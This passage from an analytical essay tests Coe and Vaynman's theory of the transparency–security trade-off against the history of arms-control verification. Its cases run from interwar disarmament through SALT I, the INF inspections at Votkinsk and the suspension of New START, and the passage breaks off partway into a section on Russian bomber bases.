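Inspecting armies and aircraft was possible, because the Allies were already doing it in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had cut the German army to 100,000 men and forbidden Germany an air force, and Allied officers in the country checked that it complied. They also had to tell civil from military aviation. Coe and Vaynman report that even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the system had worked. In 1925 the British worried about how they would keep track of Germany as the supervision wound down.

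This is decent evidence that intrusive inspection can tell an inspecting state a good deal, enough to meet something like the transparency requirement. However, from the mid-1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. The case is not evidence about the security requirement, because Germany had lost a war and had to accept inspection whether or not it felt safe.

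France wanted every country to be subject to inspection, since without inspection it could not be sure that Germany remained weaker. Wilson (1933), in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Acting Secretary of State*, reported from Geneva that the French wanted investigating committees with almost complete autonomy. The Soviet delegate largely supported them. The British said little, but Wilson gathered that they had "grave fears" about giving inspectors so much freedom and had not accepted regular inspection even in principle.

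### What inspectors would have found in Britain

The internal British papers that Coe and Vaynman use are strong evidence because officials did not write them for the public. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal Britain's stocks of war material, some of which had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Britain could tolerate the shortage only while other countries did not know about it. At a ministerial meeting in June 1933, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

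The ministers were thinking of France at least as much as of Germany. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked it. The promise would lose its value to France if French inspectors saw how little Britain had to fight with.

The two-state model does not capture this. In the model, openness is dangerous because it improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict with the state it inspects. But France was not going to attack Britain. Inspection would instead have hurt Britain by making France trust the guarantee less and, if Germany learned the same facts, by making Germany fear it less. The model also assumes that each side already knows how a conflict would turn out, whereas Britain's position depended on others not knowing. Coe and Vaynman are right that Britain resisted inspection out of fear for its security, but it feared that its bluff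 would be exposed. A model of that fear would need at least three states and some uncertainty about who was strong.

The American fear fits the transparency–security trade-off better. Officials expected to lose more from inspections than they gained, partly because Japan, a likely enemy, might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines, a likely target.

By 1933, however, the American position had softened. In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, a telegram that the President approved, the United States accepted inspection of government weapons at any time, whether in use or in storage. It also accepted checks on private stocks in warehouses or in transit, and barred inspectors only from the processes of production. The reason it gave was interference with industry and commerce, rather than the military fear that the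 theory relies on. But the compromise looks much like the one the CIA would recommend in 1951, which would let inspectors count weapons without learning how to make them.

### Other explanations for the pattern

In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman argue against a rival explanation, that states limited weapons useful for attack and kept the means of defence. They found little sign of this in conference transcripts or internal British and American discussions. Delegates did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive. Coe and Vaynman add that limiting defensive weapons saves money too.

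The record mostly supports them. In a telegram sent during the 1932 Geneva talks on tanks and published by the U.S. State Department, Wilson complained that the technical experts had given political answers when asked for technical facts. The Washington treaty also froze coast defences, which are among the most defensive weapons, and this counts against the idea that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons determined what was limited. But the treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship for protection against aircraft and submarines, so negotiators did care somewhat about the distinction. At Geneva, the dispute over definitions was an obstacle to agreement, separate from the problem of inspection.

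Another explanation is that the naval powers wanted this particular deal. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared the cost of a naval race, and Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet. The race was in battleships. Gibson (1932), in *Address Delivered by the Honorable Hugh S. Gibson*, told the Geneva conference that the Washington Conference had tackled armament at its "most conspicuous point", though he also called that point the most acute and the most threatening.

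These motives explain why the parties stood to gain from a naval treaty, but not why they could do without inspectors, so they supplement the theory more than they compete with it. But only motive explains why the treaty ended. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, although its rivals' shipyards were no harder to watch than in 1922.

The hardest alternative explanation to dismiss is that Franco-German politics would have caused the land and air talks to fail under any system of inspection. An American official history reproduced by ibiblio records that France felt unable to reduce its arms unless Britain and the United States joined a system of collective security that would enforce the limits on Germany. In May 1933 the United States promised only that it would not obstruct action against an aggressor, and only if it agreed about who the aggressor was, as the speech on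 ibiblio shows. In the model, the state that detects cheating can punish it, but France doubted that it could punish Germany without help, and better inspection would not have removed that doubt.

Britain also had substantive objections. When President Hoover proposed deep cuts in 1932, The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the British government rejected the abolition of tanks, the abolition of bombers and an immediate one-third cut in capital ships. Monitoring cannot explain the refusal to cut capital ships, because anyone could have counted them.

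Britain then gave way on inspection. In a memorandum of 29 January 1934, quoted in Hansard (1935), the record of debates in Parliament, it accepted "permanent and automatic supervision" if the powers agreed on everything else. It also proposed, according to a newspaper summary in Papers Past, that supervisors enforce a ban on military training outside the army, which was aimed at hidden reserves. Germany had already walked out of the conference in October 1933. The right-wing press in France called the plan flatly unacceptable, complaining that it offered no tangible security, as Papers Past's *Britain's Proposals* reported. Within three weeks, French newspapers were describing their government's reply to Germany as the plan's death knell, according to Papers Past's *Death Knell*.

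Coe and Vaynman write that British resistance to inspection defeated the attempts at general disarmament, and they do not mention the memorandum. This resistance was plausibly at least one of several causes up to 1933, but it does not explain the collapse in 1934, when the main dispute was over what France would get in return for letting Germany rearm.

The British concession may have meant little, since it depended on settling every other issue, and few were settled. Britain's position in a narrower negotiation offers some evidence. In late 1934 the United States proposed that inspectors visit arms factories under a convention on the manufacture and sale of weapons. When delegates discussed the draft in Geneva early the next year, Britain opposed the visits. Italy supported Britain, and Poland took a similar view. Anthony Eden, then a minister responsible for disarmament, told Parliament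 that written returns were enough because the convention set no limits that anyone could break. The Liberal leader Herbert Samuel answered that a government might report a third of what it made and secretly ship the rest abroad, and that nobody could find out without visiting the factory.

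## The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the SALT I agreement of 1972

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union stop adding to their long-range nuclear forces and let inspectors verify this. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which stopped them adding to part of those forces but did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's weapons from above. But in those years Soviet military missiles also became easier to recognise, and the Soviet Union caught up with the United States. Either change might also explain the agreement.

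### What the United States proposed in 1964

President Lyndon Johnson asked both sides to explore "freezing the numbers and freezing the kinds" of their strategic nuclear vehicles, the long-range missiles and bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. The freeze would also have covered medium-range missiles and missile defences. Freezing the kinds would have stopped each side from improving its weapons as well as from building more. A ban on improvements would have been hard to check from outside, because a photograph of a factory roof does not show whether the missiles inside have a new guidance system.

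American officials already thought they could watch some weapons without Soviet help. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964), written shortly before the proposal, listed sixteen measures that Washington might offer at the Geneva disarmament talks. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, expected nearly all of them to fit the usual American approach to inspection. The possible exceptions were a cut in strategic weapons and a ban on deploying missile defences, for which "our own means of surveillance may be satisfactory". The list also included a freeze on producing strategic weapons, but Bundy did not name it as a possible exception.

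The Joint Chiefs of Staff had less faith in unilateral intelligence. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history (1968) reports that they attacked a related plan for nuclear cuts that same month, partly because it relied on such intelligence. They also believed that the United States could "win in a race for missile quality", so they had reason to dislike a freeze on missile types even if inspection were perfect.

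The Americans also worried about being inspected themselves. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1964 paper in which officials warned about inspection of re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the decoys that would help the warheads get past defences. Consistent with this, the State Department's *Summary of Actions* (1964) records that in June the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who set American arms control policy, heard the Joint Chiefs' views and agreed to leave re-entry vehicles and guidance systems off the list of parts the freeze would control. They also asked for a secret annex on the risk that verification would compromise American intelligence sources.

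The United States seems to have cut back its proposed inspections to protect its secrets and then kept offering them. The same committee approved the verification plan after making its changes, and the American delegate gave further details in Geneva on 9 July. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far in concluding that no deal was possible because the Americans would not accept inspection of the relevant factories and could not check Soviet compliance without it.

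The United States may not have meant the freeze offer seriously. Coe and Vaynman say that it sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and that the refusal would give it the moral high ground. Bundy's memorandum also dwells on the "posture" that the proposals would present. If the freeze was such an offer, its failure is poor evidence about what monitoring made possible, since the United States was not really trying to reach a deal.

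Moscow refused the freeze. According to Time magazine, the communist delegations at Geneva argued that Western inspectors would be "NATO spies". An American analysis from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, judged that Moscow mainly worried that access would reveal targets, as it had when it refused open skies in 1955. In March 1964 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, summed up the policy that Khrushchev had defended in 1959 as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to a note in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Dobrynin was talking about closed nuclear plants, but a freeze would not have dismantled anything either, so the same rule would have excluded inspectors. In late July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard 1964).

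### What SALT I limited

President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, meaning silos and pads on land and tubes in submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launchers on land for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
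| Launchers on submarines (ceiling) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (ceiling) | 44 | 62 |

The agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. It gave no totals for these launchers, so those in the table are American counts. Each side could reach its submarine ceilings only by retiring older launchers. The treaty on defences allowed each country two sites, each with up to 100 interceptor missiles.

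Each side would verify compliance using its "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for satellites and other equipment that works from outside the other's territory. Article V of the Interim Agreement forbade each side to interfere with the other's equipment or to deliberately hide things in ways that would impede verification. Neither side had to change its existing practices for building and overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

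These promises added a little cooperation to an otherwise closed deal, like the keel-laying notices in the Washington naval treaty. They posed little security risk because they gave no foreigner access to anything. They also made the satellites more dependable, because blinding a camera or draping a net over a new silo would now break the agreement.

SALT I differed from the 1964 freeze in more than the method of checking and the choice of launchers over missiles, the only two differences Coe and Vaynman identify. It also left out bombers and medium-range missiles, and it let both sides go on improving their weapons, with a few restrictions. SALT I therefore didn't cover much of what would have needed inspectors in 1964, which makes the comparison less clean than they suggest.

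### Better cameras or more recognisable missiles

Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites raised the chance of detecting cheating from outside enough to allow a closed deal. Satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. This left missiles uncounted, and either side could have kept spares in a warehouse. But spares without launchers would have been of little use in the first hours of a nuclear war. Limiting launchers therefore probably made violations easier to detect and anything still hidden less valuable.

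The weak point in Coe and Vaynman's account is the timing. In their online appendix, they date SALT I to 1979, when the two countries signed its successor, SALT II, and write that the change in the fifteen years after the freeze talks was the launch of American spy satellites. The interval was eight years, and an American spy satellite first returned film from orbit in August 1960, more than three years before Johnson's proposal. The arrival of satellites therefore can't explain why one negotiation failed and the other succeeded. Better cameras and more frequent coverage might, but Coe and Vaynman do not show how much the American count of Soviet launchers improved. They rely on histories of the negotiations, according to which Washington dropped its demand for inspections because it had come to think satellites were enough.

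*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, gives a different account, although Vaynman co-wrote both works. It quotes an American intelligence estimate from December 1962, which found that the United States had already identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. But the space programme and the missile force "have used the same boosters and launching facilities", so an analyst could see a launch pad without knowing what it was for. Under a freeze, the Soviet Union could have gone on building missiles and called them space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe say this is why the Americans wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile sites.

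By the late 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets looked less alike. The Soviet Union was putting its missiles into hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger, still burned liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. According to a second estimate, from 1971, more complicated space missions had required the Soviet Union to develop separate boosters and launch facilities. Vaynman and Volpe infer that analysts could now easily tell the two apart, and that better satellites contributed little to this change.

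The estimates are good evidence that Soviet rockets had changed, but weaker evidence that American cameras had not mattered. Both documents were about the Soviet space programme, so it is unsurprising that they described Soviet rockets rather than American satellites. Knowing the main space facilities in 1962 is also different from being able to find and count every missile site in the country, which still required photographing the silos.

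In the bargaining model, the two accounts hardly conflict. Both imply that unilateral monitoring was too weak in 1964 and good enough by 1972. Coe and Vaynman say the cameras got better, while Vaynman and Volpe say the objects in the photographs became easier to identify. A silo helps on either account, since it is large, fixed and has no civilian purpose. They disagree on the narrower question of whether the satellites of 1964 would have been good enough to monitor the missiles of 1972. The answer matters for other weapons, because if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better cameras alone will not make a limit on something that looks civilian much easier to monitor.

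### Soviet inferiority in 1964

A simpler explanation, which Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote, is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. That would have been reason enough to reject it, regardless of any concerns about inspection.

Soviet diplomats complained about American superiority that year. In June the deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, told the Geneva conference that some Americans might be hoping for a moment in the disarmament process when only the United States could still launch a powerful nuclear strike. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took this as effectively an admission of Soviet inferiority. Zorin was objecting to an American plan for equal percentage cuts, not to the freeze, but both would have preserved the ratio between the two forces. If Moscow disliked that ratio in one plan, it is hard to see why it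 would have accepted it in the other.

By 1972 the ratio had changed to rough parity, with the Soviet Union ahead in launchers and the United States ahead in bombers and warheads. American plans had also changed. In the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs wanted to preserve nuclear superiority, according to the Pentagon's Joint History Office. But *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended holding the main land-based missile force at 1,000 while fitting some of the missiles with several warheads each. A limit on launchers would barely restrict a country with that plan, and it would stop a Soviet build-up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists military advantage among states' aims in such agreements.

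Coe and Vaynman could reply that unequal forces do not prevent a deal in their model, because the stronger side can offer better terms. The United States could have proposed a ceiling that left the Soviet Union room to catch up, and both would still have saved the cost of building beyond it. That is a fair point about the theory, but Johnson proposed a freeze on existing forces, and it is difficult to imagine the Joint Chiefs agreeing to let Moscow catch up. Explaining why the United States made no such offer probably requires the domestic politics that the model leaves out.

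Soviet inferiority may also have made the trade-off worse. In September 1964 an American delegate at Geneva, Ambassador Timberlake, wrote that the Soviet Union could hardly disclose its starting numbers without serious damage to its "political and military prestige". Britain had a similar worry in 1932, that inspectors would find its stores empty. A small force is also easier to destroy in a first strike, so each location that an inspector reports does more harm. Both dangers presumably shrank as the Soviet force grew and moved into hardened silos. SALT I further reduced the embarrassment by freezing land-based launchers without making either side declare how many it had.

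Parity therefore seems the best explanation of why Moscow became willing to stop building. But explaining why Washington stopped asking for inspectors requires some version of the monitoring argument.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal included inspectors, so the Soviet refusal does not show whether Moscow objected more to inspection or to being frozen in an inferior position. A freeze offered without inspectors would have been the cleanest test of the parity explanation. Soviet leadership papers might show whether the leaders would have accepted the same freeze under satellite monitoring alone. If they would have, inferiority was not the main obstacle, but Zorin's complaint suggests that they would have refused.

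A historian would want the American photo analysts' yearly margins of error to separate the effect of better cameras from that of more recognisable missiles. If the analysts' counts became more accurate when the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos, while the cameras stayed the same, that would favour Vaynman and Volpe. If counts of unchanged sites became more accurate when a new camera was launched, that would favour Coe and Vaynman. The working papers on the freeze would also help. In June 1964 the Committee of Principals still had four issues to resolve: controls on launchers, limits on research and prototype testing, the definition of missile defences, and aerial surveillance to accompany spot inspections. None was explicitly about space rockets, which is a small point against Vaynman and Volpe, though officials may already have settled how to handle them.

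Parity was the same for every weapon on the list, so it cannot explain why SALT I limited some and not others. The agreement limited fixed silos and submarines, which satellites could count, and left out stored missiles and mobile land-based launchers, which satellites could not count reliably. That favours the monitoring explanations. Bombers fit less well, because SALT I did not limit them even though they are large and sit on airfields where satellites could photograph them. The United States had many more bombers than the Soviet Union and had an obvious reason to keep them out of the agreement.

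Talks on a complete nuclear test ban in the same years produced no treaty, although better sensors reduced the need for inspectors there too. By July 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had once offered, would detect as much as the seven that Washington had demanded in 1963. But Moscow had withdrawn the offer and now said that no inspections were necessary, while the Joint Chiefs argued that secret Soviet tests could escape detection and shift the military balance.

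## Missile inspections from the INF Treaty to the end of New START

SALT I did not limit mobile missile launchers. Fifteen years later, on 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors check that they had been eliminated. Most of these missiles were mobile. Coe and Vaynman use the treaty as their Cold War example of an open deal.

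New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, also relied on inspectors until 2020. It broke down after Coe and Vaynman published their theory, so they could not have chosen this case to fit the theory. The case is difficult because Russia eventually said that inspections had become a danger to it, and Washington did not accept this as an excuse.

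### Why satellites were not enough

The Soviet SS-20 could reach targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could strike Soviet leaders in Moscow. Both had such short flight times that the other side would get little warning, which gave each government a reason to fire first in a crisis.

Both missiles also travelled on mobile launchers. In a 1987 speech that Coe and Vaynman cite, Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that crews could move such launchers often and at night and hide them far more easily than a silo. Satellite counts were therefore unreliable, since a satellite could photograph the same launcher in two places or miss it.

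A complete ban was easier to check than a cap in one respect, because a photograph of a single SS-20 would be enough to show a violation, without a count of the others. But the United States still had to confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed its existing missiles and was not making new ones, and satellites could not see inside factories.

### Washington's retreat from its own proposal

The United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with nearly unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused at first because inspectors in its factories might learn how it built missiles that the INF Treaty would not ban, and how many of them it had.

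American officials then noticed that the same rules would apply to them. Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and the manufacture of other weapons. Critics nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union demand to inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspection altogether. In 1988 Major General William Burns, who ran the arms control agency, told Congress that such inspections would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

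Coe and Vaynman place the "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and say the United States began to reconsider it in 1986. But the press reports of American alarm that they cite come from 1987 and early 1988, when a treaty was close or already signed. In one of these articles, the arms control specialist Jack Mendelson writes that the administration was slow to see the side effects of its own plan and began to argue about them only when agreement seemed imminent. The plan had presumably put American secrets at risk from the start, but the risk became urgent when Moscow seemed likely to accept.

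Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose abolishing the missiles, partly because the administration wanted money for new weapons and had to look interested in arms control to get it. Six years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, unexpectedly agreed.

By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly reversed their positions on inspections. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the American plan would stop inspectors at the factory gates, while the Soviet plan would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think that some of these Soviet offers were bluffs, but they also cite papers in which Gorbachev's advisers seriously discussed inspecting missile factories. When senior officials met in November 1987, less than a month before the treaty was signed, most of the remaining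 disputes were about verification, and the United States was trying to keep some of its sites off the inspection list.

### Telling two missiles apart at Votkinsk

The most difficult site was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the American government's official history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

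Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed tube without learning much else about a missile that the Soviet Union was about to deploy against the United States.

Under the treaty, the American inspectors had to stay outside the plant. Up to 30 of them lived at the gate, watched the exits day and night, and patrolled the perimeter. They measured any departing railcar that was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. If it held a missile above a certain length, they could pull the car through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, they could also look at a missile of their choice with the cap of its canister open.

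The eight openings alone would have been a weak check on small-scale cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year. If one of them was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten were disguised SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three. CargoScan could examine every missile, which is why the American government considered it essential.

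American engineers developed the equipment and had to explain it to their Soviet counterparts, but according to the official history, Soviet negotiators proposed letting inspectors use approved sensors and imaging devices. In late 1983, just after the first round of talks collapsed, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory for ideas on monitoring factory gates. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, concludes that the tools mattered because they were ready before negotiators raised the subject, and so were available when the politics changed.

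Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States assembled no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so inspectors there had less need to tell the two apart. According to the official history, Washington offered the site for reciprocity. The inspectors could examine any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or any cargo declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

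### The quarrel over CargoScan

Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's documents and operating procedures, and the Americans finished installing it late, in January 1990. According to the official history on FAS's site, Soviet officials objected a few weeks later to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the rules for operating the machine together, and the safety of its X-rays. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), a memoir in The Moscow Times by the former American inspector Justin Lifflander, adds that they wondered how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal.

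On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans wanted to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The car sat in a building in the American compound for more than a week while the two governments argued. On 9 March the inspectors looked inside the open canister and saw what appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviet side then took the car away unscanned, and two more missiles left the same day without passing through CargoScan. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

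Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month the Americans were scanning missiles. Coe and Vaynman mention a later dispute in which Soviet officials complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

An image a few centimetres wider shows more of a missile that is still in service, and an image on tape can be studied for years. The Soviets clearly still worried about exposure after signing the treaty, but their worries were specific, and the two sides could settle them by changing how the machine worked.

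### Inspections at other sites

Most inspections took place away from Votkinsk and Magna. The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. The yearly limits in the table come from the State Department's text of the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the counts from chapters of the official history posted by FAS.

| Kind of inspection | What inspectors did | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked each side's opening declaration | 31 Soviet inspections at 21 American sites; the two sides together recorded 7,681 items |
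| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles | 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had given up its banned activities | Depended on how many sites closed |
| Short-notice | Visited current and former missile sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Watched the exits of one plant in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for up to 13 years |

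Inspectors got a much closer look at the missiles that were going to be destroyed. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading an American team to the Kapustin Yar test range for the first Soviet elimination under the treaty. The hosts opened both ends of the canister and gave the team complete access to an SS-20. A missile that its owner is about to destroy has few secrets worth keeping, so this part of the treaty involved little trade-off. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

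The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new missile with a range the treaty banned, neither side could demand an inspection to settle the matter, as RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* points out. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Whether the danger shrank or the decision-makers changed

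Coe and Vaynman argue that the INF Treaty became possible because both governments came to see the trade-off as mild. This is a slightly odd description of the American side, because American officials decided that "anytime, anywhere" inspections were too dangerous and designed narrower ones. The inspections changed more than the officials' assessment of risk did, which fits the theory just as well.

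Better inspection methods explain less about the Soviet side. Moscow was offering more access than Washington wanted, so something else must have reduced Soviet resistance to inspections.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Soviet leaders discovered their old fears about inspections were exaggerated. Several Soviet agencies studied the question and reached that conclusion. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would also teach the Soviet Union useful things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find the Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspections had basically been meant to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman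 conclude that inspections threatened some officials' positions but would hardly have affected the balance of power.

But Akhromeyev's objection also makes sense as a military one. NATO's planners would have wanted to know which Soviet divisions were in disarray. Coe and Vaynman count Britain's fear of exposing its empty stores in 1932 as a security risk, but they count a very similar Soviet worry as embarrassment. On this reading, the information was as useful to an enemy as before, but the decision now belonged to politicians who thought an attack unlikely and had other uses for openness, including closer control over their own arms industry.

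The second reading seems to explain the timing better. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev more than a year before the treaty and several years before CargoScan began operating, and Gorbachev offered intrusive inspections in April 1987, so the scanner can hardly have persuaded him. The quarrel of 1990 also suggests that Soviet officials still thought the SS-25's design worth protecting. However, the August 1986 debate concerned armies in Europe, and a general's shame about badly run divisions is weak evidence of what an enemy could do with the dimensions of a missile stage.

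Soviet General Staff studies from before and after Gorbachev came to power in 1985 could help decide between these readings. If the officers' estimates of the damage from a given inspection fell, Coe and Vaynman are right about the reassessment. If the estimates stayed the same and politicians ignored them, the theory still explains why the inspections took the form they did, but the change of leadership explains why Moscow accepted inspections at all.

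### New START's inspections and the pause of 2020

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and capped the missiles, launchers and bombers that could carry them. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification method that the treaty inherited from earlier ones. The two sides regularly exchange data on every weapon the treaty covers and report changes, so that each weapon stays listed until its owner destroys or converts it. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites at short notice to check the data.

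Under New START, each country had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to a US statement reported in Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia's suspension of new START treaty "invalid"*. Inspectors at a missile base could pick a missile and count its warheads, which no satellite could have done. The host kept the warheads under covers that hid their design but, like CargoScan, let the inspectors check the one fact they needed.

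The system worked for about a decade. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, notes that the two countries carried out the treaty despite difficult relations. They kept inspecting each other after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, so hostility alone was evidently not enough to stop the inspections.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports. They were still discussing how to resume them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

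### When Moscow began to mention the air bases

On 8 August 2022 Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection, using a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian ministry complained that Western sanctions had stopped normal flights to the United States, that American allies had closed their airspace to the aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors faced no such obstacles travelling to Russia. The ministry also mentioned the pandemic and promised to cancel the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems. It did not mention any attack on a Russian base or any secret that inspectors might learn.

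In late November Russia also postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty, and Russian officials said the decision was political, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

Ukrainian drones first struck two of Russia's bomber bases, Engels and Dyagilevo, in December 2022. The next month, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov linked the attacks to New START in an interview reported by Sputnik International (2023). He said Ukraine had tried to hit long-range aviation sites with American technical help and intelligence, found it strange that Washington would then demand inspections, and asked whether the Americans wanted to check "the consequences of these attacks".

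The Russian government then officially adopted this argument. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), issued on 8 February, called the American requests "openly cynical" because Ukraine had tried to hit the facilities that the Americans wanted to inspect. President Vladimir Putin repeated the point on 21 February when he announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia suspends participation in New START Treaty*, 2023). Another Foreign Ministry statement that day described the strikes as American attempts to "probe" the defences of sites covered by the treaty.

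Moscow linked inspections to the strikes repeatedly and at the highest level, but it did so about five months after it had shut the inspectors out. The strikes were also only one of its many complaints. In the 21 February statement, it also objected to American missile defences, to more than 100 American weapons that Washington had converted or renamed so that they no longer counted, to the nuclear forces of Britain and France, and to the American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia.

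Washington rejected these arguments. In January 2023 American officials replied that the exemption clause was meant for particular conditions at particular sites, and that Russia had named neither. They also said that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States. After the December strikes, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had denied that the United States had encouraged or enabled Ukraine to hit targets inside Russia. Washington's main argument, set out in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, was that the war did not release Russia from its obligations. Blinken said after the suspension that the United States would discuss limits on strategic arms whatever else was going on in the world.

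This reply addressed the legal question better than it addressed Russia's fear of inspections. A treaty can require a state to admit inspectors even when doing so has become dangerous. If Russian officers really believed that an inspector's report might reach Ukrainian drone crews, being told that the treaty was still in force would not have reassured them much.

### What remained without inspectors

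Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped sending the other notifications the treaty required. In response, the United States held back much of its own information, and the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called its countermeasures lawful.

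For the next three years the limits survived somewhat like a closed deal, with each side relying on its own intelligence. In January 2025 the State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russian compliance. It nevertheless had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, according to the passage quoted in Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. It also thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. This is roughly what Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, because unilateral monitoring could rule out a large build-up but could not show how many warheads were on each missile.

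### Whether Russia had to leave its bombers in the open

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones launched from trucks to hit bombers parked at several Russian air bases. A claim then spread that New START had made the raid possible by requiring Russia to keep its bombers where satellites could see them.

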